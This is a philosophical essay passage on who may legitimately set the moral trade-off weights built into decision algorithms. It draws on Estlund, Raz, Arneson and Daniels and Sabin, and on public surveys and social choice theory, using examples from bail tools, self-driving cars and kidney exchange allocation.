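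Estlund argues that these suspicions, though easy to raise, don't rule out majority voting, because equal votes don't put one group of citizens permanently under another, as extra votes do. Nobody should have that extra power without a justification. This rule works well for a dying patient, who can decide for herself if the panel may not. It helps less in a bail hearing, where someone has to decide how much risk to accept.

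### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting your will to someone else's. He defends his "service conception" of authority, which has three conditions and holds that authorities are there to help people act on reasons they already have.

Under the first condition, normal justification, someone has authority over you only if you would act better on the reasons that apply to you by following their directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. A hiker lost in fog who wants to reach the valley alive will probably do better by obeying a mountain guide than by studying the map.

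Under the dependence condition, directives should rest on reasons that apply to the people who receive them. The guide violates it if he chooses a dangerous route because it passes his brother's café. A company that limits Mia's alcohol only to protect itself from lawsuits violates it too.

The independence condition limits authority to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for yourself. A matchmaker might find you a better husband than you would find on your own, but most people think the choice should still be yours.

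Unlike Estlund, Raz does not require that reasonable people accept the expert's claim to know better. If the guide really knows the mountain, he may have authority over a hiker who reasonably doubts his knowledge. An ethics panel that met Raz's conditions could therefore have authority over the devout patient.

Suppose the panel tells doctors to switch off the shocks for every patient with a week to live. Of 100 such patients, 80 would want this if they fully understood their situation, and 20 would want to keep the shocks. If they decide for themselves after a short conversation, 30% of each group choose wrongly, perhaps because they misunderstand what the device can do. So 70 patients get what they would want with full understanding if they decide for themselves, compared with 80 if doctors follow the panel.

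That doesn't give the panel authority over all 100. Raz's test applies to each person separately. He has suggested that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, though most people are. Following the panel raises the chance of the right result from 70% to 100% for patients in the larger group, but lowers it from 70% to zero for those in the smaller group. The doctors can't tell which group a patient belongs to without talking to her.

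Even these figures depend on the assumption that the right result is whatever the patient would want if she fully understood. Jane's doctor, who thought switching off her defibrillator was a kind of assisted suicide, would say the panel is wrong about all 100 patients, while someone who thinks doctors should always prevent pain would say it is right about them all. Everyone can see whether the hikers reach the valley, but these two could watch the same 100 deaths and still disagree about whether the panel had helped. Without an agreed standard, neither can show the other that the first condition holds.

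If a patient's options are on a par, the panel can't meet the condition by choosing between them, because neither choice would be a better response to her reasons. Experts can still help when people need a common rule, by getting everyone to follow the same one, and they don't need to have found the best rule to do this. For example, transplant hospitals have reason to use the same kidney equation even if another is equally good, so that patients can't gain waiting time by choosing a hospital with a more generous one.

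Raz's independence condition matters most when the decision is about someone's own life or death. Suppose Jane would mistakenly choose to keep the shocks on, but would want them off if she understood everything. She would get a better result by following the panel, so to defend her right to decide, we have to say that making this choice herself matters more than making it well. Some rights clearly work like this, such as Stone and Mittelstadt's example of a girl who may choose dinner on her birthday whatever her brother prefers. But the condition doesn't tell us which decisions are like this, so two people could accept it and still disagree about Jane.

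The case for letting people decide for themselves is weaker when their choices affect others. Sarah, in the self-driving car, already has a reason not to kill the child. On Raz's account, a regulator could have authority over her by helping her act on that reason, unless it were more important that she decide for herself. That is hard to believe when a child's life is at stake.

Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, objects that authority cannot depend only on how sound the decisions are. If he is right, a legislature could have a claim to obedience that an expert panel lacks, even if both chose the same trade-off weight for the same reasons.

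### Would good results be enough?

According to adambrown.info's reading notes, *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, Richard Arneson argues that people should choose whichever of democracy and autocracy has the best results. He thinks the evidence favours democracy, but that this is uncertain and could change.

On this view, it is hard to see why a mistaken objection should stop an expert from ruling. Suppose a panel's policy would prevent 50 deaths a year, but the public has reasonable but mistaken doubts about the panel. If Estlund's requirement blocks the policy, 50 people die each year because the public was wrong about the panel.

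Estlund answers that people who care about the truth should also care about the truth about justification, and perhaps a justification has to be acceptable to some people who are wrong. This shows only that his requirement could be true. He also notes that the requirement applies to itself. If someone like Arneson is reasonable and rejects it, it seems to fail its own test. If rejecting it is enough to disqualify him, the test looks biased in the requirement's favor. Estlund concludes that defenders of the requirement have to claim it is true, and can't just argue that it is acceptable. In a later draft, Estlund (2019) asks how robust the requirement of democracy is when the alternatives would produce better decisions.

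In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan concedes to Estlund that rule by the competent seems to violate the acceptability requirement. He thinks universal suffrage is worse, because citizens have a right to have any political power over them exercised by competent people, and in a competent way. He would therefore restrict voting to people with enough political competence. In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues against Estlund that the requirement does not rule out giving some citizens extra votes.

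The right Brennan describes would give Jane good grounds to complain about a programmer who knew nothing about dying patients and set her device by guesswork. It doesn't help her choose between two competent panels that disagree. It also doesn't show that a competent panel is entitled to overrule her, since she might be competent to make the decision too.

Valentini thinks the value of democracy depends on the kind of reasonable disagreement people have about justice. Where the disagreement is thin, we should value democracy only for its results, if at all. Where it is deep, as she thinks it usually is in real politics, justice requires democracy. A dispute over how many wrongly jailed people are as bad as one missed reoffender could easily be deep, in which case good results would not be enough to settle who should decide.

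Daniel Viehoff objects to expert rule without relying on Estlund's requirement. In *Authority and Expertise*, he argues that the only plausible case for obeying experts is that it compensates for our own unreliability or similar failings. That works only if a policy of obeying them doesn't create much the same problem. A hiker who can't read a map can still recognise a licensed guide, but if you can't judge how much pain is worth a week of life, you will probably also struggle to judge which ethicist can. McGrath's difficulty about identifying good moral judges therefore limits whom the experts can have authority over.

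Arneson's view also requires some way to tell good results from bad ones. He can say that a correct trade-off weight exists even if nobody agrees on it, and that a panel using it would produce the best results. But a designer who doesn't know the correct weight can't use this argument to show that her panel should decide.

### Fair decisions without agreed principles

When people can't agree on what results to aim for, they may still agree on a fair way to decide. In the 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed this idea for insurers and public health systems, which have to refuse some treatments that would help. People don't agree on the principles that should guide these decisions. Most think very sick patients should have some priority, for example, but they disagree about how much, and about when small benefits to many people outweigh a large benefit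 to one.

Daniels and Sabin's approach, "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions. Under the publicity condition, the organisation must publish its decisions and the reasons for them. The relevance condition requires reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources. A treatment's cost would usually count, but an executive's friendship with the manufacturer would not. Patients and doctors must be able to appeal, and the organisation must be able to revise its policies when new evidence or arguments appear. Finally, someone must enforce the other three conditions through public regulation or voluntary arrangements.

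One dispute they studied concerned women with advanced breast cancer who wanted high-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant. Insurers had to decide whether to pay for it before good trials existed, and patients who were refused had little time to wait for them. Randomised trials later found that the treatment did not help these women live longer. Insurers that paid for it would have needed a way to change their policy, and those that refused would have owed their patients more than a statement that their experts agreed.

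A designer could meet most of these conditions by publishing the trade-off weight in her software, explaining it, and letting people challenge both the weight and its effect on their own case. Ordinary software makes this hard. If nobody recorded why a developer chose a threshold, there is no explanation to publish. A patient also can't appeal if she doesn't know that a threshold affected her treatment.

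A fair procedure can still lead to a decision based on poor reasons. Suppose an insurer pays for treatments that cost up to $30,000 per year of healthy life. A $200,000 operation would give each of two patients ten more years. One is otherwise healthy, so the operation costs $20,000 per healthy year and the insurer pays. The other uses a wheelchair, and the insurer counts each of her years as 0.6 of a healthy one. Her ten years count as six, at about $33,300 each, so the insurer refuses. The insurer could publish this rule, defend it to a fair-minded panel as good value for money, and hear her appeal, but the rule would still treat the same ten years as worth less because she is disabled.

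Daniels and Sabin could reply that she can raise this objection on appeal. That is an advantage over a secret rule, but it helps her only if the people who hear the appeal recognise that she has a good reason. Deciding who is fair-minded and which reasons are relevant takes moral judgment, so the procedure can't entirely replace it.

Estlund gives another reason why fairness isn't enough. A coin toss treats everyone equally, since no one can affect the result, but hardly anyone would want to make laws that way. He compares democracy to a jury. A proper trial gives a jailer a duty not to free a convicted prisoner even if the jury was wrong, partly because trials are better than chance at finding out who is guilty. On this model, experts' testimony makes the verdict more reliable, but the jury has the authority to decide.

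### What a fair explanation leaves out

A judge who decides bail by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant, even if she tells him exactly how she decided. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, use this example to show that openness is not enough. They argue that decision-makers owe people due consideration, which means responding properly to their moral claims when making the decision.

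Part of this duty concerns evidence. Grant and colleagues imagine a court that has an accurate risk tool but instead uses TEALEAVES, which produces random scores. The court jails a harmless man who got a high score and releases an equally harmless man who got a low one. The first man can complain both that he was jailed despite being harmless and that the court treated him worse than the other man for no reason.

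Average accuracy doesn't fully fulfil the duty either. Suppose a defendant has a long criminal record because of a brain tumour. Surgeons have removed the tumour, and his neurologist testifies that he is no longer dangerous. A tool that has no information about tumours will still rate him as high risk. If the judge ignores the neurologist, she wrongs the defendant, however accurate the tool is across thousands of others.

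Some evidence is off limits even if it improves predictions. For example, an employer should not use an applicant's race to predict how well she will work. A model can use such evidence without anyone intending it. Amazon abandoned a hiring tool that had learned to downgrade CVs containing the word "women's".

For these reasons, Grant and colleagues think decision-makers often have a duty to avoid "black box" systems, meaning flexible models with a great many inputs and rules that are hard to discover. Such a system might treat everyone named Aloysius as extremely dangerous, and the name is so rare that the rule would hardly affect the system's overall results. Grant and colleagues accept that human judges are hard to inspect too, and that this is some reason not to rely on them. But there is often a third option, a simpler model with readable rules, and they cite evidence that such models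 often predict about as well as the complicated ones.

It may be wrong to leave some decisions to a model, even one with readable rules. In another example from Grant and colleagues, a court replaces each juror with a computer model that would reach the same verdict as that juror, for the same reasons. They think this wrongs the defendant, because nobody from his community considers his case and takes responsibility for convicting him. They call what is missing "agential consideration", which only a full moral agent can give.

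The example won't persuade people who care only about the verdict, since every verdict stays the same. It is more convincing if punishment is partly a way for citizens to hold one another to account, which a machine cannot do for them. Grant and colleagues allow that the benefits of using the models could sometimes outweigh the objection.

Putting a person in charge doesn't solve the problem if she automatically accepts what the machine recommends. A judge who uses a risk score can still give a defendant proper consideration, but only if she examines his circumstances herself. An expert panel can't do this for her in advance, because it considers a type of case without knowing the particular defendant.

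### One bail decision

The strict setting of the risk tool described at the beginning wrongly flags 100 more people than the lenient one but misses 50 fewer reoffenders. Suppose the developer consults eleven criminologists, who all say that missing one reoffender is as bad as wrongly flagging four people. The developer therefore sells a court the tool with the strict setting. It flags Ruth, who would not have reoffended, and the judge jails her until her trial. The lenient setting would have cleared her.

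Estlund would say that Ruth can reasonably doubt the criminologists' moral judgment, perhaps because few of them have spent a night in jail, so the court can't justify jailing her by saying that they know best. But he could accept the decision of an elected legislature that had heard their evidence and chosen the same setting. He could accept it even if it was a mistake, provided reasonable people could agree that the legislature's way of deciding was better than chance.

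Raz's conditions apply more naturally to the judge than to Ruth, because the judge is the one following the tool. The judge has reason to protect the public and not to jail harmless people. If the tool predicts reoffending better than she does, she may do better by relying on its predictions. But she can't show that she would also do better by adopting the criminologists' weight. The independence condition doesn't give Ruth a right to decide, since hardly anyone thinks defendants should set their own bail.

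On Arneson's view, legitimacy depends entirely on whether the strict setting has better results. That setting catches 50 more reoffenders but wrongly flags 100 more people. If the correct weight is 4, the 50 reoffenders count as much as 200 wrongly flagged people, so the strict setting is better. If the correct weight is 1, they count as much as only 50, so the panel has made things worse even though it was unanimous.

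Daniels and Sabin wrote about rationing treatment, but applied to jailing people, their conditions would require the court to publish the weight and explain it. Preventing violent crime would count as a relevant reason, but the developer's fear of bad publicity would not. Ruth could appeal, the court could change the setting, and someone outside the court would check that it took appeals seriously.

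Grant and colleagues would ask whether the court could use a simpler tool, whether the judge considered evidence the tool did not use, and whether she made the decision herself. If the judge jails everyone the tool flags, Ruth has a complaint even if the tool's setting is correct.

On all these views, the criminologists' agreement does not by itself give the court the right to jail Ruth. Raz and Arneson could treat it as evidence that the panel is right, but only to the extent that there is reason to think criminologists are good judges of this question. On all these views, the court can still use what criminologists know about who reoffends, and the judge has some reason to consider reliable evidence that the tool has missed, although Arneson would want to know whether letting judges consider such evidence improves the results.

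Arneson and Estlund would disagree most deeply if the criminologists were right that the weight is 4. Arneson could accept the panel's choice because it leads to less harm, but Estlund would still ask who gave the panel the power to make it.

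## Can the people affected set the standard instead?

The public might have the right to choose the trade-off weight for Ruth's bail hearing even if criminologists do not. A designer could ask the people affected by a machine's decisions and set the machine according to their answers. For self-driving cars, Germany put the moral questions to a panel of experts, while researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put them to anyone who visited a website.

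### Experts and the public on the same crash

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving in 2016, and its 2017 report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, set out 20 rules. Its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers, according to the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. The rules put human life before property. In an unavoidable accident, they forbid any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, according to iMOVE Australia's summary. The commission accepted that manufacturers may program cars to reduce the number of injuries in general. But it thought a real dilemma, such as a choice between one life and another, depends too much on the situation for anyone to standardise the answer in advance.

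Under these rules, the car in the tunnel case can't treat the fact that children have longer to live as a reason to save the child. The rules don't make clear what the car should do instead. Under another rule, those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people. This may be a reason to save the child, though people could disagree about whether someone who runs into the road is uninvolved.

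The Moral Machine, the online game about unavoidable crashes, collected about 40 million choices from players in 233 countries and territories. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018. On average, players preferred to spare people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

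The players favoured children over older people, a distinction by age that the German experts had forbidden. If millions of votes could make a policy right, they would also justify cars that spare executives before homeless people, because players on average preferred that too. Awad and colleagues rejected the idea that votes could make a policy right. They thought governments should know that refusing to favour children would be unpopular, so that officials could be ready to explain the decision.

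The players were also volunteers, many of them young men. Even with a more representative sample, the game would have limited what players could express. Someone who thought a car should ignore age still had to choose between an old person and a young one, and could not vote for the German rule.

The commission's members could give good reasons for their ban, such as the equal worth of every person, but their expertise did not entitle them to impose it. In 2021 the German parliament wrote a similar ban into its law on autonomous driving, which gave the rule the democratic authority that the experts lacked. Neither the commission nor the parliament settled the tunnel case, and the survey could only show what many people would choose.

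### From public choices to weights for a kidney exchange

Researchers have gone further with donated kidneys, building an algorithm that makes decisions based on the public's views. Many patients have a friend or relative who would give them a kidney but is not compatible. A kidney exchange lets these patients trade donors. If Ann's husband can donate to Ben, and Ben's sister can donate to Ann, both patients get a transplant. Surgeons operate on everyone in a trade at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own friend or relative has received a kidney.

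Finding the best set of trades among hundreds of pairs takes a computer. Often several sets give the same number of transplants but to different patients, so the system needs a way to break the tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, point out that committees usually set the priorities in such systems ad hoc. They tried to derive the priorities from ordinary people's judgments instead.

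They first asked 100 people, recruited on a website for paid online tasks, to name four facts about patients that ought to affect who gets a kidney and four that ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something that ought to count and 10 times as something that ought not to. The counts were 53 and 5 for behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, and 44 and 9 for general health. Most people did not think race was an acceptable factor.

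Freedman and colleagues reduced each of the top three to two values, which gave eight kinds of patient. Each of the 289 people in a second group then chose between the two kinds in all 28 possible pairs.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Share of choices won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
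| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their games. If two patients have scores *p* and *q*, the model predicts that a random participant will choose the first with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*). Between the healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily and the healthy 70-year-old who hardly drinks, the predicted probability of choosing the 30-year-old is 0.103/(0.103 + 0.070), or about 60%.

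The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Then, among the sets of trades that reach that number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. It never gives up a transplant to help a higher-scoring patient, because nobody had asked participants whether, for example, two patients of one kind matter more than three of another.

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years each. The old and new algorithms both found matches for about 62% of pairs. The old one treated all eight kinds of patient alike, while the new one matched the top kind nearly twice as often as the bottom kind. Most of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

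Breaking ties greatly changed some patients' chances and turned a narrow preference into a fixed rule. If about 60% of people would choose the younger heavy drinker over the older light drinker, an algorithm that has to choose between them will pick the younger one every time.

The exact scores hardly mattered. When Freedman and colleagues replaced them with numbers between 0.993 and 1 that kept the same order, the algorithm matched nearly the same kinds of patient. A designer who only needs to break ties may therefore need only the public's ranking of patients. The ranking would not be enough if the algorithm also had to decide how many extra transplants a high-ranking patient is worth.

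Freedman and colleagues offered the method as a demonstration and did not recommend using their weights. They thought that a real exchange should involve patients, donors and surgeons, and that whoever judges the cases should be able to get expert advice, for example on the prospects of someone whose skin cancer is in remission.

### What people mean by their choices

A choice between two patients doesn't show why someone made it. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 American adults, asking them to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that makes the rules for allocating kidneys. The participants discussed which facts about patients should count, chose between patients in three pairs, and explained their choices. Everyone saw two of the same pairs. In one pair, 14 of the 20 chose the same patient, and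 in the other, 12 did.

Participants often agreed that a fact mattered but for different reasons. Some counted time on the waiting list because they took it as a sign of urgency, some because it meant years of suffering on dialysis, and some because they thought it fair that those who have waited longest should go first. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because they worried that the patient would not look after the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness.

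Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or similar rules that a simple set of weights can't represent. One, for example, thought it mattered a lot whether a patient had dependent children, but not whether they had one or two. Suppose someone like this would give up five years of expected life to favour a parent of one over a patient with no children, but would not give up even one year to favour a parent of two over a parent of one. If a model adds up years of life plus *d* for each child, the first choice requires *d* to be more than 5 and the second requires it to be less than 1. No value of *d* fits both choices, even though the person's view is clear.

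Many participants said weighing the factors came closest to what they were doing, but they could only say which factors mattered more, not by how much. Four changed their minds about something during the interview, and six were unsure of their decisions. Thirteen thought AI could be useful for allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted people to use it cautiously. One liked the idea of following a computer's answer without feeling guilty, which is the relief Danaher hopes machines can bring.

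Twenty people are too few to show how common these ways of thinking are, and the reasons people give may not be what led to their choices. But the interviews cast doubt on whether designers can infer the public's values directly from its choices.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. They showed people the same pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the layout so that people would be less likely to notice the repetition. In the larger of two studies, which recruited 82 people, participants made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs, but only 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs.

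A larger study had similar results. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, these participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. More than 1,400 people had taken part, so those who kept coming back may well have been more consistent than most.

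Some of this is probably inattention, but some of it may be moral learning. Over the sessions, many of the steadier participants came to rely more on the factors they considered most important. They may have worked out what they thought, or they may have been tired, and it's impossible to tell which from their choices alone. For participants whose answers and apparent reasoning both shifted a lot, a model trained on their choices was wrong about 16 percentage points more often than for the steadiest group.

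If some of these choices are hard cases, a person who picks Ann on Monday and Ben on Thursday hasn't made a mistake, because neither patient has the better claim. But a designer who surveys people only once, on Monday, will record a preference for Ann and build it into the machine.

When people change their answers, the changes may cancel out in a large group. They matter more when the group is nearly evenly split. On one of Boerstler and colleagues' controversial pairs, for example, 52.9% of answers favoured one patient. In a group of 82 people, that would be about 43 to 39, and three people switching to the minority side would reverse the result.

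A survey can let people say that they don't prefer either patient. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), Duncan McElfresh and colleagues asked 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. They let 62 people answer "flip a coin" and made another 60 choose a patient. The votes split significantly differently in the two groups, even with each coin flip counted as half a vote for each patient. Counted this way, the group that could flip a coin gave the more popular patients 718.5 votes and the others 211.5. If undecided people picked at random when forced to choose, the two splits should have been the same. So the survey's designer influences the result just by deciding whether to offer a coin flip.

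### Could a language model stand in for the public?

Surveys are slow, and a designer might hope that a language model can predict what people would choose. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared people's answers in the earlier kidney studies with those of models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which are no longer their makers' latest.

In one experiment, each model answered 14 of the questions 60 times. People gave the less popular answer 17.31% of the time, while the eight models in that comparison gave it between 0.24% and 6.19% of the time. The comparison is partly unequal because one model's repeated answers are not like those of 60 different people. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would use one model for everybody, so what matters is whether its answers reflect the range of public views.

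The models' priorities also differed from people's. The models usually agreed with people when one patient was clearly the better choice, but on several controversial pairs most models favoured the patient whom most people had not chosen. People tended to put age before drinking, while many models did the opposite. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, however else the patients differed.

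The models rarely chose to flip a coin when Dickerson and colleagues gave them that option, even though people often did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

Training models on human decisions improved their predictions. Dickerson and colleagues trained models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on each person's next ten. One small model, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 58% of these choices correctly to 77%, about as good as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. When the training data included coin flips, the models learned to express indecision but were bad at predicting when people would. In most cases where a model predicted a coin flip, the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than three quarters of people's actual coin flips.

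A designer therefore can't ask a model instead of surveying the public, at least not a model of this generation. And collecting people's decisions to train the model would bring back all the difficulties of interpreting those decisions.

### When majorities go round in a circle

Suppose the designer solves these problems and knows exactly what everyone thinks. An exchange wants to adopt one of three rules for breaking ties. Rule A favours the patient who would gain the most years of life, rule B the one who has waited longest, and rule C the one with the most dependents. A hundred people rank the rules.

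| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A (years gained) | B (longest wait) | C (dependents) |
| 35 | B (longest wait) | C (dependents) | A (years gained) |
| 25 | C (dependents) | A (years gained) | B (longest wait) |

A majority of 65 to 35 prefers A to B, 75 to 25 prefer B to C, and 60 to 40 prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle, so whichever rule the exchange adopts, most people would prefer another.

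Any of the three rules can win, depending on how the exchange counts the votes. If it counts only first choices, A wins with 40. If each person gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, a method called the Borda count, B wins with 110 points to A's 105 and C's 85. If the exchange holds a vote between A and B and then puts the winner against C, C wins.

The Bradley–Terry model, which Freedman and colleagues used, would rank B first. When people compare every pair equally often, it ranks the options by how many comparisons they win in total, as the Borda count does. The designer would get three scores, which would not show that 65 of the 100 people prefer A to B.

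The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a better voting method can't remove the difficulty altogether. He considered methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and showed that none can meet all of three conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. No single person should always get their way. The Borda count fails the second condition, because B beats A when C is on the list but loses to A when it isn't.

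Majority preferences don't form a cycle when people are choosing a single trade-off weight and each prefers a weight closer to their own to one further away on the same side. If five people's preferred weights are 3, 5, 8, 10 and 20, then 8 beats every alternative, because the people at 8, 10 and 20 prefer it to anything lower and those at 3, 5 and 8 prefer it to anything higher. So voting can work better for deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed illness than for choosing among years gained, waiting time and dependents. But the vote doesn't show that 8 is the right weight, or that these five were the right people to ask.

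### Does counting views avoid moral judgment?

Some designers turn to the public because they don't want to impose their own moral views. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, a paper at the AI, Ethics, and Society conference (AIES), Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that this "merely relocates" moral judgment. Someone still has to decide who counts, what to ask them, and how to combine their answers.

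Freedman and colleagues' study shows each of these decisions at work. It counted the views of online workers, not of patients waiting for a kidney. The survey gave age as an example answer, which probably led more people to mention it. Only 18 people mentioned dependents, so the second stage left dependents out. But when interviewers in Keswani and colleagues' study later asked 20 people directly about dependents, 12 said dependents should count. An algorithm built on answers to the direct question could have favoured different patients, even if nobody's values had changed.

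Baum and Slavkovik add that some decisions shouldn't go to a vote. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that a fair method should leave certain matters to the individual, though he also proved that this can conflict with other reasonable requirements. Someone who objects to nudity, for example, should be able to have their phone block such pictures, however many other users disagree. In the more serious case of Jane's defibrillator, other patients have no more right than a panel of cardiologists to decide whether it should shock her while she is dying.

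Vincent Conitzer and colleagues had argued for the other side in 2024, saying that developers who train AI on people's conflicting judgments should use social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Developers already combine such judgments, often without noticing that they have chosen a voting rule. With the theory, they can see that choice and predict what each rule will do. Conitzer knows the difficulties well because he worked on most of the kidney studies described above.

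Conitzer and colleagues want, among other things, a voting method in which adding a near copy of an option doesn't change which option wins. Anyone can test a method for this property. Suppose the exchange adds A2, a slightly reworded version of rule A that everyone ranks just below the original. With four options, a first choice gets three points, a second gets two and a third gets one. A now has 205 points and B has 145, so A wins, although B won before and nobody has changed their view of the original three rules. Under the Borda count, whoever writes the list of options could add near copies to get the result they want. An exchange that knew this might choose another method.

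This is a good reply to the complaint that aggregation hides moral choices, because people can't argue about a rule until someone states it. It works best when the question is how to combine answers. The theory helps less with deciding who should vote, and it can't settle which desirable property to give up when no method has them all. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject voting either. They want designers to state these choices, justify them and let people challenge them, and social choice theory helps with all three.

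### Facts from experts, weights from the people affected

A designer could also have experts establish the facts and the feasible options, and let the people affected decide how much each consideration counts.

The best-known attempt is WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends donated food to organisations that can use it. Choosing where a donation goes can mean weighing a neighbourhood's poverty against a long drive. The system had data on distance, poverty, and when each organisation last received food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each built a model of how they would weigh these facts, either by comparing pairs of cases or by writing down a rule. For each new donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings into a list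 of recommendations using a Borda count.

Lee and colleagues found that participants felt their models represented their beliefs, and that taking part improved both the fairness of the procedure and the distribution of the food. Participants also discussed how much each group's votes should count and gave the charity's staff the largest share, partly because the staff knew the whole operation. This again gives experts more power over the weights, but it is easier to accept than Mill's proposal for extra votes because the people who gave the staff this power would be affected by the results.

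The stakes were also low, and everyone had chosen to work with the charity. An organisation that thought the system unfair could leave and look for food elsewhere. Patients can't leave a kidney exchange as easily, so their participation is much weaker evidence that they consent to its rules.

The division of labour would still improve the kidney surveys. Many of the people interviewed cared about age only because they assumed that younger patients would gain more years from a transplant. If doctors estimate that a 30-year-old and a 50-year-old would each gain ten years, these people have no reason to prefer the younger one, but a model trained on ages alone would still choose the 30-year-old. If the survey gave the doctors' estimates, the designer could see who still wanted age to count. Someone might think that a 50-year-old has already had a longer life and should wait, and transplant doctors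 have no special standing to tell that person they are wrong.

Experts can also get the facts wrong, as they did when the old kidney function equation kept Black patients from building up waiting time. And they can bring in their own weights when they decide which options are feasible, as doctors can when they choose which treatments to mention to a patient.

Dividing the work doesn't protect people whom the majority would rather not help. In Freedman and colleagues' survey, a 70-year-old who drank heavily and had had skin cancer lost about 94% of the comparisons, and patients like her are probably too few to change the result by voting. An exchange could adopt a limit like the German ban, so that nobody loses a kidney because of their age, however people vote. It could also explain its decision to her and let her appeal, as Daniels and Sabin recommend. If voters put heavy drinkers last because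 they expected the new kidneys to fail, doctors could check whether hers was likely to. If voters wanted to punish her for drinking, the exchange would have to defend that reason without relying on the number of people who shared it.

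## What can a designer do when no standard is agreed?

A designer can survey everyone a machine will affect and still find that they want different trade-off weights. In the earlier example, a hospital's doctors miss 40 illnesses and raise 100 false alarms in 1,000 cases, while a machine misses 20 and raises 200. The hospital has to choose even though some patients think a missed illness is as bad as three false alarms and others think it is as bad as ten.

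### Acting only where the disagreement makes no difference

The economist Amartya Sen met a similar problem when he compared inequality in different countries. Reasonable measures of inequality sometimes rank the same two countries in opposite ways. In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), Sen proposed keeping only the rankings that all the measures share, which he called the intersection approach. If every measure shows more inequality in Brazil than in Sweden, we can say that Brazil is more unequal, but we leave the two countries unranked if the measures conflict.

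A designer can treat each defensible trade-off weight as a separate measure and compare the machine with the doctors on each. They do equally well at a weight of 5. If all defensible weights lie between 6 and 10, the machine does less harm at all of them. The designer only has to check the two ends of the range, because both harm totals rise in a straight line as the weight rises. If the defensible weights run from 3 to 10, the doctors do better at 3 and the machine does better at 10, so the comparison doesn't settle which to use.

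When no standard is agreed, a designer should look for another option before taking a side. Raising the machine's threshold, as in the earlier example, gives 30 misses and 100 false alarms.

| | Harm at a weight of 3 | Harm at a weight of 6 | Harm at a weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 220 | 340 | 500 |
| Machine, original threshold | 260 | 320 | 400 |
| Machine, higher threshold | 190 | 280 | 400 |

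The higher threshold is at least as good as every other option at every weight from 3 to 10, so the hospital can adopt it even while people still disagree about whether the original machine was better than the doctors.

Sometimes more than one option remains. If someone's weight is 12, the original threshold does slightly less harm than the higher one (440 against 460), so the two settings are unranked, but the doctors are still ruled out. Sen thought it could be reasonable to pick any option that no other option beats, even if none is best. His example was Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it can't tell which is better, although either would be better than starving.

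The approach also works patient by patient. Someone with a weight of 3 wants an alarm when the chance of illness is above 25%, and someone with a weight of 10 wants one above about 9%. The machine could raise the alarm above 25%, stay silent below 9%, and refer everyone in between to a doctor. If 200 of 1,000 patients fall in between, the machine decides the other 800 cases in a way both people would accept. This works only if the machine's estimates are accurate and the doctors have time for 200 conversations. Unless the doctors ask these patients what they want, they will decide the disputed cases using their own weights.

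### Who decides which weights are defensible?

If everyone's weight is between 6 and 10, one newcomer with a weight of 4 can leave the decision unsettled. A company that wants to sell the machine therefore has a motive to call 4 unreasonable, and its opponents have a motive to find someone who holds it. Accepting every weight that anyone holds doesn't solve the problem, because someone will hold almost any number and the machine will hardly ever be allowed to act.

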